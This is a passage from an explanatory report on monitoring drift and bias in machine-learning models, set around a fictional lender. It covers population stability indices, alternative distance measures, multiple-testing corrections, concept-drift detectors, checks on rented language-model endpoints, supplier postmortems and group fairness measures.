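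Potgieter and colleagues tested the upper cut-off of 0.25 on a million simulated datasets per condition, treating the reference shares as known exactly. With ten equal bins and no shift, samples of 50 reached the cut-off in 23.6% of cases. The chi-squared approximation gives about 19%, so it underestimates false alarms when each bin is expected to hold only five records. When they simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1, samples of 50 reached the cut-off in 55% of cases and samples of 500 in 0.03%.

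They present this last figure as a failure to detect a moderate shift. That is a little harsh, because a true PSI of 0.1 only calls for investigation under Lewis's rule, and most samples of 500 would have landed in the investigation range. The inconsistency is a more serious problem, because the same shift would lead a bank to rebuild its model more than half the time in a small portfolio and almost never in a larger one.

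### How well the calibrated test works

Ba checked the chi-squared rule by drawing 10,000 pairs of samples from unchanged populations and counting how often the test raised an alarm at the 5% level. With five bins, the rate was 5.8% for samples of 100, 5.1% for samples of 500 and 5.0% for samples of 1,000. Using three or ten bins made almost no difference for samples of 1,000. The rule therefore works well for a lender with thousands of applications a month and slightly less well for one with a hundred.

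It is a far more serious mistake to use m, the size of the current sample, as the factor when both sets of shares are estimated. That factor is right when the reference shares are known exactly, but it ignores the random error in an estimated reference. In Ba's simulations with equal samples of 1,000, this mistake raised the false-alarm rate from 5.0% to 31.6%.

Changing the formula helps much less than dropping the fixed cut-offs. Ba also ran the G-test, a standard test for comparing two sets of counts, and its false-alarm rate matched that of the calibrated PSI at every sample size. Potgieter and colleagues compared the PSI with their own Population Resemblance Statistic, which is the simplified sum Σ (q − p)²/p from above. They used samples of 20 to 1,000 records with no drift and checked how closely each measure followed the chi-squared distribution. In small samples, the PSI's average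 was up to 8% off and its variance up to 30% off. The simpler sum had the right average in small samples too, and its variance was stable from about 50 records. This gives a small lender some reason to prefer the simpler sum.

A calibrated test can still make a small change look important. In one of Ba's worked examples, a bank's chatbot sorts customers' requests into five categories, with 5,000 requests in each of two weeks. Balance enquiries rise from 25% to 33% of requests. The PSI is 0.036, well under the customary cut-off of 0.10, but the calibrated statistic is about 90, against a limit of 9.49. Ba calls the customary cut-offs misleading because they would trigger no action, yet the change is small by Ba's own scale, and Ba writes that it is no emergency. The 0.10 cut-off is a poor test of whether anything has changed, although "little change" describes this case fairly. Ba advises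 reporting the strength of the evidence together with the estimated size of the shift, its margin of error and the categories responsible.

### Other ways to measure the distance

The PSI doesn't depend on the order of the bins. If applicants leave the safest band, the index is the same whether they reappear in the next band or in the riskiest. It also can't be computed when a bin is empty, because the logarithm becomes infinite. Some analysts leave out that bin's term, which can hide a large change. If a band that held 20% of applicants empties and the other four grow from 20% to 25% each, the remaining terms add up to only 0.045.

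Sudjianto and Burakov warn that a single rare bin can also dominate the PSI and cause a false alarm. A bin that grows from 0.1% to 3% of records adds 0.099 to the index by itself.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each sample with an equal mixture of the two. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. For small shifts it is roughly one-eighth of the PSI, so it gives nearly the same information on a different scale and needs its own cut-offs. It works better than the PSI when some categories are rare or empty, and Ba recommends it in those cases. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, it is less sensitive. It also ignores the order of bins.

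The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic does use the order of the values. For each possible value, it compares the share of records at or below that value in the two samples, and it reports the largest gap. It needs no bins for a continuous variable such as income, so the analyst has fewer choices to make. With 10,000 records in each sample, the limit at the 5% significance level is a gap of about 0.019. Potgieter and colleagues point out that the limits are harder to work out for categorical data, because they depend on the reference shares. The statistic is also weak at detecting changes in the tails, where only a small share of records can move, and it doesn't measure how far they move.

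The Wasserstein distance measures that. It is the smallest average amount by which values would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, and it has the same units as the variable. In an invented example, the lender's assistant starts to ignore the decimal point on 1% of payslips and records incomes 100 times too high. If the average income is $50,000, the Wasserstein distance is $49,500. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is at most 0.01, and with five income bands the PSI is about 0.0004, so neither would normally raise an alarm at 10,000 records. Because the Wasserstein distance is so sensitive to extreme values, a single absurd one can set off its alarm. Its units also make it hard to compare across features, and it has no general table of limits like the chi-squared one.

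Applied to three invented changes in the lender's five score bands, each of which held 20% of applications in the reference month, the measures give these results:

| Current shares, bands 1 to 5 | PSI | Jensen–Shannon | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein, in bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 18, 20, 22, 25% | 0.030 | 0.0037 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 15, 25, 20, 22, 18% | 0.030 | 0.0037 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0, 25, 25, 25, 25% | infinite | 0.075 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

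In the top row applicants drift steadily towards higher risk, while in the middle row most of the movement is between neighbouring bands. The PSI and the Jensen–Shannon divergence do not distinguish the two rows, but the Wasserstein distance is more than three times as large for the top row.

Lenders usually apply all of these measures to one feature at a time, which would miss a change in how features combine. For example, the largest debts could move to the applicants with the lowest incomes while the distributions of income and debt each stay the same.

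Text and images have no natural bins at all. One solution is to run each document through a neural network that converts it into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar documents. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the two sets of embeddings. The analyst chooses a function, called a kernel, that gives a pair of embeddings a score near 1 if they are close together and near 0 if they are far apart. The squared MMD is

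average score within the old set + average score within the new set − 2 × average score between the sets.

If both sets come from the same population, an old and a new document are on average as similar as two old ones, and the result is close to zero. To see how large a value chance would produce, the analyst pools the documents, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates, usually hundreds of times. The alarm limit is the value that only 5% of these random splits exceed.

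With MMD, the lender might notice that a large payroll company had redesigned its payslips. It could also apply MMD to tables of numbers, where the method can detect changes in how features combine. But MMD can only detect changes that the embedding preserves. A network that mostly captures layout may give nearly identical embeddings to payslips for $3,000 and $8,000. The result also depends on the kernel and doesn't show which aspect of the documents has changed. Because MMD compares averages, a few unusual documents among 10,000 barely affect it. The calculation is slow, since comparing two sets of 10,000 documents involves about 200 million pairs.

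Another option is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If it does better than guessing on records left out of its training, the two sets differ. Ba notes that this approach usually relies on a rule-of-thumb cut-off for the classifier's performance and does not directly measure the size of the shift.

No single measure suits every kind of data, and there are so many that choosing one is difficult. In *Metric Hub*, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) collected 60 data quality metrics for medical machine learning, 18 of which compare distributions. They provide decision trees that narrow the choice by type of data and purpose, and urge users to record their reasons, settings and thresholds. This record also makes it harder for a team to switch to a less sensitive distance measure after an alarm.

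### False alarms from many tests

A scoring model may have dozens of inputs, and software can easily test each one daily. If the lender tests 50 independent inputs a day at the 5% level, it will get an average of 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day, even if nothing changes. At least one input will raise an alarm on 92% of days. That adds up to 75 false alarms in a 30-day month, and staff would probably stop reading them long before the month ended.

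The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 50 features, each test then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. However, the tests also miss more real changes. With five bins, the limit for the calibrated PSI rises from 9.49 to 18.47, so a shift has to produce a PSI nearly twice as large to trigger an alarm.

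The Benjamini–Hochberg correction accepts some false alarms but limits their share of the flagged features. It uses each feature's p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The lender ranks its 50 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 1/50 of 5%, the next with 2/50 of 5%, and so on. It then flags the feature with the largest p-value that is within its limit, and every feature ranked before it.

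Ba illustrates this with 50 tests, whose ten smallest p-values run from 3 in a trillion to 0.048. An uncorrected test would flag all ten, since each is below 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg flags six features. The sixth p-value is 0.002, within its limit of 0.006, but the seventh is 0.008, just over its limit of 0.007, and all the later ones exceed their limits too. Bonferroni, with a single limit of 0.001, would flag five.

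If the tests are independent, the procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features, at or below 5%. The procedure suits a team that will investigate a list of features and can tolerate an occasional wasted check. However, on a day when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, and the lender will still get at least one on about one such day in 20, or some 18 days a year.

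The features of a loan application are rarely independent; income, for example, affects the ratio of debt to income. Without correction, there are still 2.5 false alarms a day on average, but they tend to cluster, with quiet days and then a day when many related features cross their limits together. Staff could easily mistake a cluster for strong evidence of drift, when it may be one chance fluctuation counted several times.

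The correction also covers only the tests in a single batch. Ba calculates that testing even one feature weekly at the 5% level gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Some methods control errors over time, such as a cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations until they pass a limit. Ba mentions several but does not develop them.

Cumulative methods also help with slow drift. Suppose the shift in the lender's score bands happens in ten equal monthly steps. The PSI between one month and the next is about 0.0003, which at 10,000 records per sample adds about 1.5 to a test statistic with a limit of 9.49, so most of these steps would go unnoticed. The same drift would probably pass the limit by the third month if each month were compared with the original reference month. The lender should therefore keep a fixed reference, even if it also compares each month with the previous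 one to catch sudden changes. Seasonal changes also show up as drift against a fixed reference, so if students apply every September, a comparison with the previous September may be more useful.

### A detectable change and a harmful one

With enough records, a test will detect differences too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues try to solve this by testing whether the population has moved more than the organisation can tolerate, rather than whether it has moved at all. The tolerance, δ, is the largest acceptable change in any bin's share. Their method gives a green, amber or red result based on δ and a chosen larger multiple of δ.

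This is close to what a key risk indicator needs, but their recommended way of setting δ weakens it. They tie δ to the random error of the shares, which shrinks as samples grow. In their settings, δ is about 4 percentage points for a portfolio of 50 borrowers in five bins and about 0.15 points for one of 10,000 borrowers in 20 bins. A bank's appetite for risk is unlikely to differ that much just because one portfolio has more customers. They say the recommended formula is only one possible choice, but they also say an organisation can't choose δ freely because the statistical approximation depends on it.

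They can also be linked to losses. If no bin's share has moved by more than δ, the average predicted default rate can't have changed by more than δ times the sum of the bins' predicted default rates. Suppose the lender's five bands have predicted default rates of 2, 4, 8, 14 and 27% (invented figures), which add up to 55%. In the worked example, the largest change in a share was 5 percentage points, so the average predicted rate among applicants could have risen by at most 2.75 points. It rose by 1.45 points, from 11% to 12.45%.

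Even overwhelming statistical evidence of drift does not show whether the lender is worse off. The lender only approves applications that score below 0.10, the first three bands. After the shift, it approves 5,300 applications instead of 6,000. The predicted default rate on those loans rises from 4.7% to 4.9%, but expected defaults fall from 280 to 262 because there are fewer loans. If the model's scores are still accurate, it is working as intended, and the lender is turning away more of the risky applicants. The lender has lost some business, which may matter to the sales team.

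The direction of a shift also matters, but the PSI doesn't measure it. If the shares had moved the other way, to 25, 22, 20, 18 and 15%, the PSI would still be 0.030, but the lender would approve 6,700 loans and expect 298 defaults. Shifts in different features can also offset each other, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out. One feature may push applicants' predicted risk up while another pushes it down, leaving the average unchanged. An analyst who watched only the average would wrongly conclude that the population was stable, so the lender needs to track both the features and their combined effect on its decisions.

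A harmful change can also be too small to detect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of the month's 10,000 applicants have forged payslips good enough to put them all in the safest band. That band's share rises from 20% to 20.8%, and the PSI is about 0.0004, which the calibrated test would usually miss. If all 100 default, the lender's expected defaults rise from 280 to about 377.

Some of the most costly changes do not affect the inputs. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of higher inflation or interest rates, which can make it harder for people to repay while the measured population stays stable. In the lender example, the hypothetical recession added 60 defaults to each month's loans, but applicants could report the same incomes, debts and jobs as before. The PSI would then show only the usual random variation, however many applications the lender collected.

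## Measuring drift in a model's performance and behaviour

Concept drift is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the correct answer. P(X) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(Y | X) is the probability of an outcome given those inputs. In the notation of *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020), covariate shift changes only P(X), while concept drift changes P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) changes too. For the invented lender, X is what applicants report and Y is whether they default. The recession that its input checks could miss is concept drift because it changes P(Y | X). The direct way to detect concept drift is to compare the model's predictions with the ground truth.

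### Waiting for the ground truth

Accuracy is a lagging indicator because the lender must wait twelve months to learn the full outcome of each loan. In the hypothetical recession, it had two months to react before the extra defaults exceeded its tolerance. If it waits a year for the first complete result, it will have made 72,000 loans, with 720 extra defaults among them.

A borrower can default in the third month, but the lender cannot confirm until the twelfth that a borrower has not defaulted. The recent loans with known outcomes are therefore all defaults, and an error rate calculated from them would make the model look useless. The lender should instead compare loans of the same age. For example, it can check whether a larger share of borrowers miss one of their first three payments now than a year ago.

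Suppose that 15% of the borrowers who eventually default miss one of those payments, and hardly anyone else does (these figures are also invented). In an ordinary month, 42 of the 280 expected defaulters would miss one, compared with 51 of 340 in the recession. A count of 42 varies by about 6 by chance, so one month's loans would not be enough to distinguish the recession's effect from random variation. Four months' loans would give 204 missed payments instead of 168, with random variation of about 13, which is fairly clear evidence. But four months of lending and three of waiting add up to seven months, which is less than a year but still far beyond the two-month limit.

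Repayment records also can't show whether refused applicants have become safer than the model predicts, in which case the lender is losing good customers.

The assistant is much easier to check, because an employee can compare the income it recorded with the payslip. Methods that monitor a running error rate suit this kind of task best.

### The Drift Detection Method

Gama and colleagues proposed one of the best-known such methods in 2004. The Drift Detection Method borrows from factory quality control, where engineers plot the share of defective products and intervene when it rises too far. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) gives the formulas. After each case, the method updates the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, which measures how much chance would move it:

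s = √(p(1 − p) / number of cases)

The method stores the error rate p and its standard deviation s from the point at which p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus twice the stored s, and an alarm when it reaches the stored p plus three times the stored s.

Suppose the lender's staff check the assistant's records one by one and mark a record as wrong if any detail is wrong. In this invented example, the lowest point comes after 1,000 records, of which 100 are wrong.

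1. The stored error rate is 100/1,000 = 0.10.
2. The stored standard deviation is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) = 0.0095.
3. The warning level is 0.10 + 2 × 0.0095 = 0.119.
4. The alarm level is 0.10 + 3 × 0.0095 = 0.128.

The vendor then changes the language model, and the assistant starts to get 20% of records wrong. If the errors arrive evenly, the warning comes after about 110 more records and the alarm after about 240. The overall error rate is still only 11.9% when the alarm comes, because it includes the 1,000 earlier records. A longer history delays the alarm further. If the change came after 10,000 records with the same 10% error rate, the alarm would take about 640 more records.

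A smaller change may never set off the alarm. If the error rate rises from 10% to 12%, the warning comes after about 1,900 more records, but p + s then levels off near 0.121, well below the alarm level. A fifth more errors might matter a great deal to the lender, which would then have to act on the warning or set its own limit.

*From XAI to MLOps* (2024) associates the warning with 95% confidence and the alarm with 99%, but these levels don't correspond to the method's false-alarm rates. The method adds the current standard deviation to the current error rate, so the error rate only has to rise by about one standard deviation for a warning and two for an alarm. It also repeats the check after every case, which, like testing many inputs, makes false alarms more likely. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) explains that the method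 expects the error rate to fall or stay constant as cases accumulate. This assumption, which underlies the stored minimum, makes sense for a model that keeps learning. The lender's models don't learn between updates, so their lowest error rate is partly luck, and a return to normal can look like deterioration.

According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), the method also stores the cases that arrive after the warning and uses them to rebuild the model if the alarm follows. In the example, that would be about 130 records, which might be enough to diagnose a problem with payslips but would be too few to replace a training set of 200,000 loans.

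A variant, the Early Drift Detection Method, tracks the number of cases between one error and the next. At a 10% error rate the average gap is about ten cases, and at 20% it is about five. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes this variant as better suited to gradual change. Both methods need the correct answer for every case, so for the lender's loans either would detect a doubling of errors a year late, even though it would need only a day or two's worth of lending to do so.

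### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to avoid the wait by estimating accuracy from the model's confidence. They work best with a calibrated classifier, whose probabilities match the frequency of outcomes. If a calibrated model gives many applicants a 0.8 probability of default, about 80% of them will default.

Suppose such a model gives four applicants scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and predicts default whenever the score is above 0.5. It predicts default for three of them, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 of being right. It predicts repayment for the last, with a probability of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Its expected accuracy is the average:

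(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.75

The estimate doesn't require knowing whether any of the four applicants repaid. If the lender attracts more borderline applicants, the model's average confidence falls and so does the estimate, a year before repayments confirm the drop.

If a model's confidence scores are unreliable, an accuracy estimate based on them needs correction. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* sorts labelled cases into bins by confidence and records how often the model was right in each. A confidence of 0.8 might then be corrected to 0.7. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes two other approaches. Difference of Confidence assumes that accuracy has fallen by as much as average confidence has. Average Thresholded Confidence picks a confidence cut-off and counts predictions above it as right and the rest as wrong.

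Importance weighting doesn't use confidence at all. It reuses old cases with known answers and gives more weight to those that resemble the current ones. For example, if students made up 5% of last year's borrowers and defaulted at 8% while everyone else defaulted at 4.5%, the overall rate was about 4.7%. If students now make up 20%, the expected rate is 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 4.5% = 5.2%. (These figures are invented.)

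All of these methods fail under concept drift, because they assume that borrowers with the same inputs still default as often as before. In an ordinary month, the model predicts 280 defaults among the lender's 6,000 approved loans, so its expected accuracy on them is 95.3%. In the recession, there are 340 defaults and the true accuracy falls to 94.3%, but the estimate is still 95.3% because the applicants' details, and therefore their scores, haven't changed. Two groups of applicants can have identical details and scores but default at different rates, and any method that uses only the details and scores must give both groups the same estimate. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023) cites earlier proofs that no consistent estimator exists without assumptions about the kind of shift.

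False inputs can even move the estimate in the wrong direction. If the assistant records some applicants' incomes as double the true figure, the scoring model rates them as safer and its average confidence in repayment rises. The lender would see its estimated accuracy improve while it approved worse loans.

There is little evidence on how well the estimators work under such mixed changes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied them under strong assumptions about the source of the change, and tries to handle population changes and data quality problems that occur together. An estimator's success on a test that holds P(Y | X) fixed is little evidence of how well it would work in a recession. The lender could use such an estimate to follow changes in its mix of applicants, provided that it doesn't report the number to its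 board as measured accuracy.

### Input drift and lost accuracy

A statistical alarm about inputs would be more useful if it reliably preceded a loss of accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested this using COVID-19 as a natural experiment, because the pandemic suddenly changed which patients came to hospital and what their lungs looked like. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a model for detecting 14 findings such as pneumonia.

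To detect drift, the researchers converted each image into a list of numbers, added the model's 14 outputs, and used maximum mean discrepancy to compare older and newer images. They measured performance with the AUROC, which is the probability that the model scores a random image with a finding higher than a random image without it. The drift test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave after a delay, while the AUROC barely changed.

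Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift, and recommend that hospitals monitor inputs as well. The same result means that a risk indicator based on drift is a poor guide to lost performance, because even a pandemic did not noticeably reduce the model's average accuracy on the task it was built for. However, the model was not built to detect COVID-19 specifically, so its stable accuracy doesn't show that it was as useful to doctors as before. The answers used to score the model also came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such software too.

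They then created artificial shifts by adding more patients of one kind. When they changed the share of patients from each hospital site, the averaged performance measures moved by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings moved more. The drift test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase to detect a shift towards patients over 65, and the researchers could not explain the difference. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried.

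The study covers one hospital group and one type of image, so it can't show how often input drift precedes lost accuracy elsewhere. It does support a narrower use of drift alarms, which is to help an organisation decide when to pay for new correct answers. Kore and colleagues suggest this for cases where those answers are slow or expensive to get. It would work for the lender's assistant, because staff can re-read a few hundred payslips in a day, but not for the scoring model, because next year's defaults haven't happened yet.

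A drift alarm can also show that a routine accuracy check has gone out of date. Suppose staff check 90 payslips from large employers and 10 from small ones each month, and the assistant reads 95% of the former and 80% of the latter correctly. They measure 93.5%. If applicants from small employers grow to half of the total, the true figure falls to 87.5%, but staff who keep the 90–10 split will still measure 93.5%. (These figures are invented.)

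### Fixed test prompts and the ChatGPT study

A company that rents a language model faces another kind of drift when the supplier changes the model. The company can monitor this with a fixed set of test prompts whose correct answers it knows. The lender might keep 200 payslips, run them through the assistant every week, and compare the recorded incomes with the true ones. Since the payslips never change, a change in the results must come from the assistant or from chance.

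The best-known early study of drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT at the time. One test asked the models whether a number was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the result from the paper's first version, in which GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 primes correctly in March and only 2.4% in June.

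Every number in that test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical commentary, repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". According to the commentary, neither version could tell whether a number was prime. It distinguishes between a model's capability, which comes mostly from its long initial training, and its behaviour, which suppliers regularly adjust with cheaper fine-tuning. On this view, the test had detected a change in behaviour and no loss of capability.

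Chen and colleagues later tested the models on 500 primes and 500 composites. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The researchers traced part of GPT-4's decline to the instruction to reason step by step. In March this instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points, but in June the model mostly did not follow it, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

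The new figures weaken the claim that GPT-4 was only guessing in March, but they don't refute it. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit is enough to identify them. The commentary's test had excluded numbers with small factors for this reason. If GPT-4 still recognised 97.6% of the primes, an overall score of 84.0% means that it recognised about 70% of the composites, not much more than the two-thirds that are easy to identify.

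The distinction between ability and behaviour matters less to a company that depends on the model than to a researcher. According to the commentary, a change in behaviour can break a working product even if the ability is still there. In another of the study's tests, GPT-4 got worse at producing code that ran directly, partly because it had started adding text around the code. Software that expected only code would have failed, although a programmer could have removed the extra text in seconds.

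The lender can take two precautions from this dispute. Its test set should include different kinds of correct answer, such as payslips with high, low and missing incomes, so that a change in the assistant's default guess isn't mistaken for a change in skill. It should also count wrong incomes separately from correct incomes in the wrong format, because they need different fixes. Chen and colleagues also measured the share of answers that differ between two versions, which would help here because it can reveal a change even when gains and losses cancel out and leave accuracy the same.

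### Testing whether an endpoint still serves the same model

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. A supplier can also change the model behind an endpoint, the address to which customers send requests, without changing the name. It might fine-tune the model or quantise it, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save money.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, detect changes in a model by comparing two samples of responses. A customer sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the endpoint, or to one endpoint at two different times, and collects several responses to each prompt. The test measures the difference between the two samples using maximum mean discrepancy, and scores two responses as similar if they have the same tokens (words or parts of words) in the same positions. With 25 prompts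 and an average of ten responses to each, it detected quantised or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of simulations.

Gao and colleagues applied the test in summer 2024 to 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had published. Chance would produce only one or two such results at the study's 5% significance level. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on companies that resell access to well-known models, cautions that a pass doesn't prove that the endpoint serves the right model, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

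The test needs so many responses that running it every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by using the probabilities that some suppliers return with each token. They send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the logarithms of the most likely candidates' probabilities. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over many requests. The researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five small models and measured how well three methods distinguished them from the originals, using a score where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

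| Method | What it compares | Score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fixed algebra questions | Share of correct answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the fixed questions is its lower cost, since the two methods' margins of error overlap. Its main drawback is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many suppliers' models, returned the probabilities.

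They also monitored 189 real endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four involved models whose weights (the learned numbers that define a model) are public, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers could not confirm most of the suspected changes. Two suppliers said they could not share details, and two others did not reply.

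In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, published a few months later, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method that works without probabilities. They look for prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. With the model's randomness setting at its minimum, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but these prompts sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which only one token appears. They found such prompts for about three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they examined. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. One supplier confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one model to a different one.

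None of these tests shows whether a change is for the worse. An update to the supplier's hardware could set off an alarm without changing any of the incomes that the lender's assistant records. The lender could run a cheap change test every hour and test the assistant on its 200 payslips whenever there was an alarm, and once a week in case the hourly test missed a change.

### Degraded responses at Anthropic

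Suppliers can miss such changes in their own models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models respond worse in August and September 2025. From 5 August, the first bug sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The second bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in software that prepares the model for Google's chips, sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

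Throughout this period, Anthropic was running benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups of users. It writes that its evaluations did not capture the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not at first connect them with that day's traffic change.

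The lender's weekly test would probably have missed the misrouting too. At a rate of 0.8%, fewer than two of its 200 payslips would reach a wrong server in an average week, and in one week out of five none would. If the assistant normally got 95% of incomes right and a wrong server tripled its error rate to 15% (invented figures), accuracy would fall by only 1.6 percentage points even when misrouting peaked at 16%. Chance alone can change the result of a test that size by about as much. In practice, the damage was also concentrated among certain users, because someone whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

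Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that customers use. A similar episode followed in 2026. On 14 April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints about Claude's performance. Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in its products, chiefly the programming tool Claude Code. On 4 March, the company had reduced how long the model reasons by default. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

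Neither the models nor the API that other companies' software uses had changed, so testing the API would not have revealed the problems. A single-question test of the product would not have triggered the bug in idle sessions. To catch such problems, the lender has to test its whole assistant as staff and applicants use it, including the lender's own instructions to the model and long or interrupted sessions.

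Users' complaints alerted Anthropic in both years, although at first the company found them hard to distinguish from ordinary grumbling. The lender can collect a more orderly signal by logging each correction staff make to an income the assistant recorded. In an invented example, if staff normally correct 200 of 10,000 records a month, chance moves the count by about 14, so a rise to 250 would stand out within a month. The count also depends on how closely staff check the records. As they come to trust the assistant, they may correct fewer mistakes even if it makes as many as before.

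## Indicators of bias

An indicator of bias has to compare groups, because good overall accuracy can hide worse results for a smaller group. The fictional lender must first decide what to compare, because several measures that sound fair can give conflicting results for the same model.

### Four measures from one table

Suppose the lender runs a trial with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. It records whether the scoring model would approve or refuse each applicant, then lends to all 2,000 and waits to see who repays. (The trial is invented, and its default rates are far above the lender's usual ones to keep the arithmetic simple.)

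| Model's decision and outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, repaid | 740 | 480 |
| Approve, defaulted | 60 | 120 |
| Refuse, repaid | 60 | 120 |
| Refuse, defaulted | 140 | 280 |

The selection-rate ratio is the lower approval rate divided by the higher one. If a model approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, the ratio is 0.75. The demographic parity difference is the higher rate minus the lower one, which is 20 percentage points in this example.

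Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same false-positive rate and the same miss rate. A false positive here is an applicant whom the model would refuse but who repays. The false-positive rate is 7.5% in group A (60 of 800 repayers) and 20% in group B (120 of 600). A miss is a defaulter whom the model would approve. The miss rate is 30% in both groups, so the model fails equalised odds only because its false-positive rates differ.

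Calibration within groups requires applicants with the same score to default equally often in every group. In this trial the only scores are "approve" and "refuse". Among applicants the model would refuse, 70% default in each group. Among those it would approve, 7.5% default in group A and 20% in group B, so the model is not calibrated. (The 7.5% and 20% match the false-positive rates only because of the round numbers.) The model does meet a weaker condition called predictive parity, which requires only equal precision across groups, because its precision is 70% in both.

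The first two measures need only the lender's decisions. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) calls this an understandable reason for New York City to have chosen the selection-rate ratio for its law on hiring software, but warns that equal ratios do not show that a system judges individuals accurately. Equalised odds and calibration also require the ground truth for people the lender would normally turn away. In the trial, lending to those 600 people led to 420 defaults. The lender could instead lend to a small random sample of them, but the margin of error would be wider.

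### The four-fifths rule and small samples

The best-known threshold for a selection-rate ratio is the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies set out for employers in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The trial's ratio of 0.75 would fall below this threshold. The rule covers jobs, not loans, so a lender that uses it is adopting a convention from employment.

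*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) notes that the EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it comes from small numbers. The result also depends on whether a lender compares approval or refusal rates. Approval rates of 98% and 92% give a ratio of 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold, but the second group's refusal rate is four times the first's.

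Sample size matters even more. Suppose the lender approves 60% of one group and 48% of another, so that the ratio is exactly 0.80. For n applicants per group and approval rates p and q, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

√((1 − p)/(np) + (1 − q)/(nq)).

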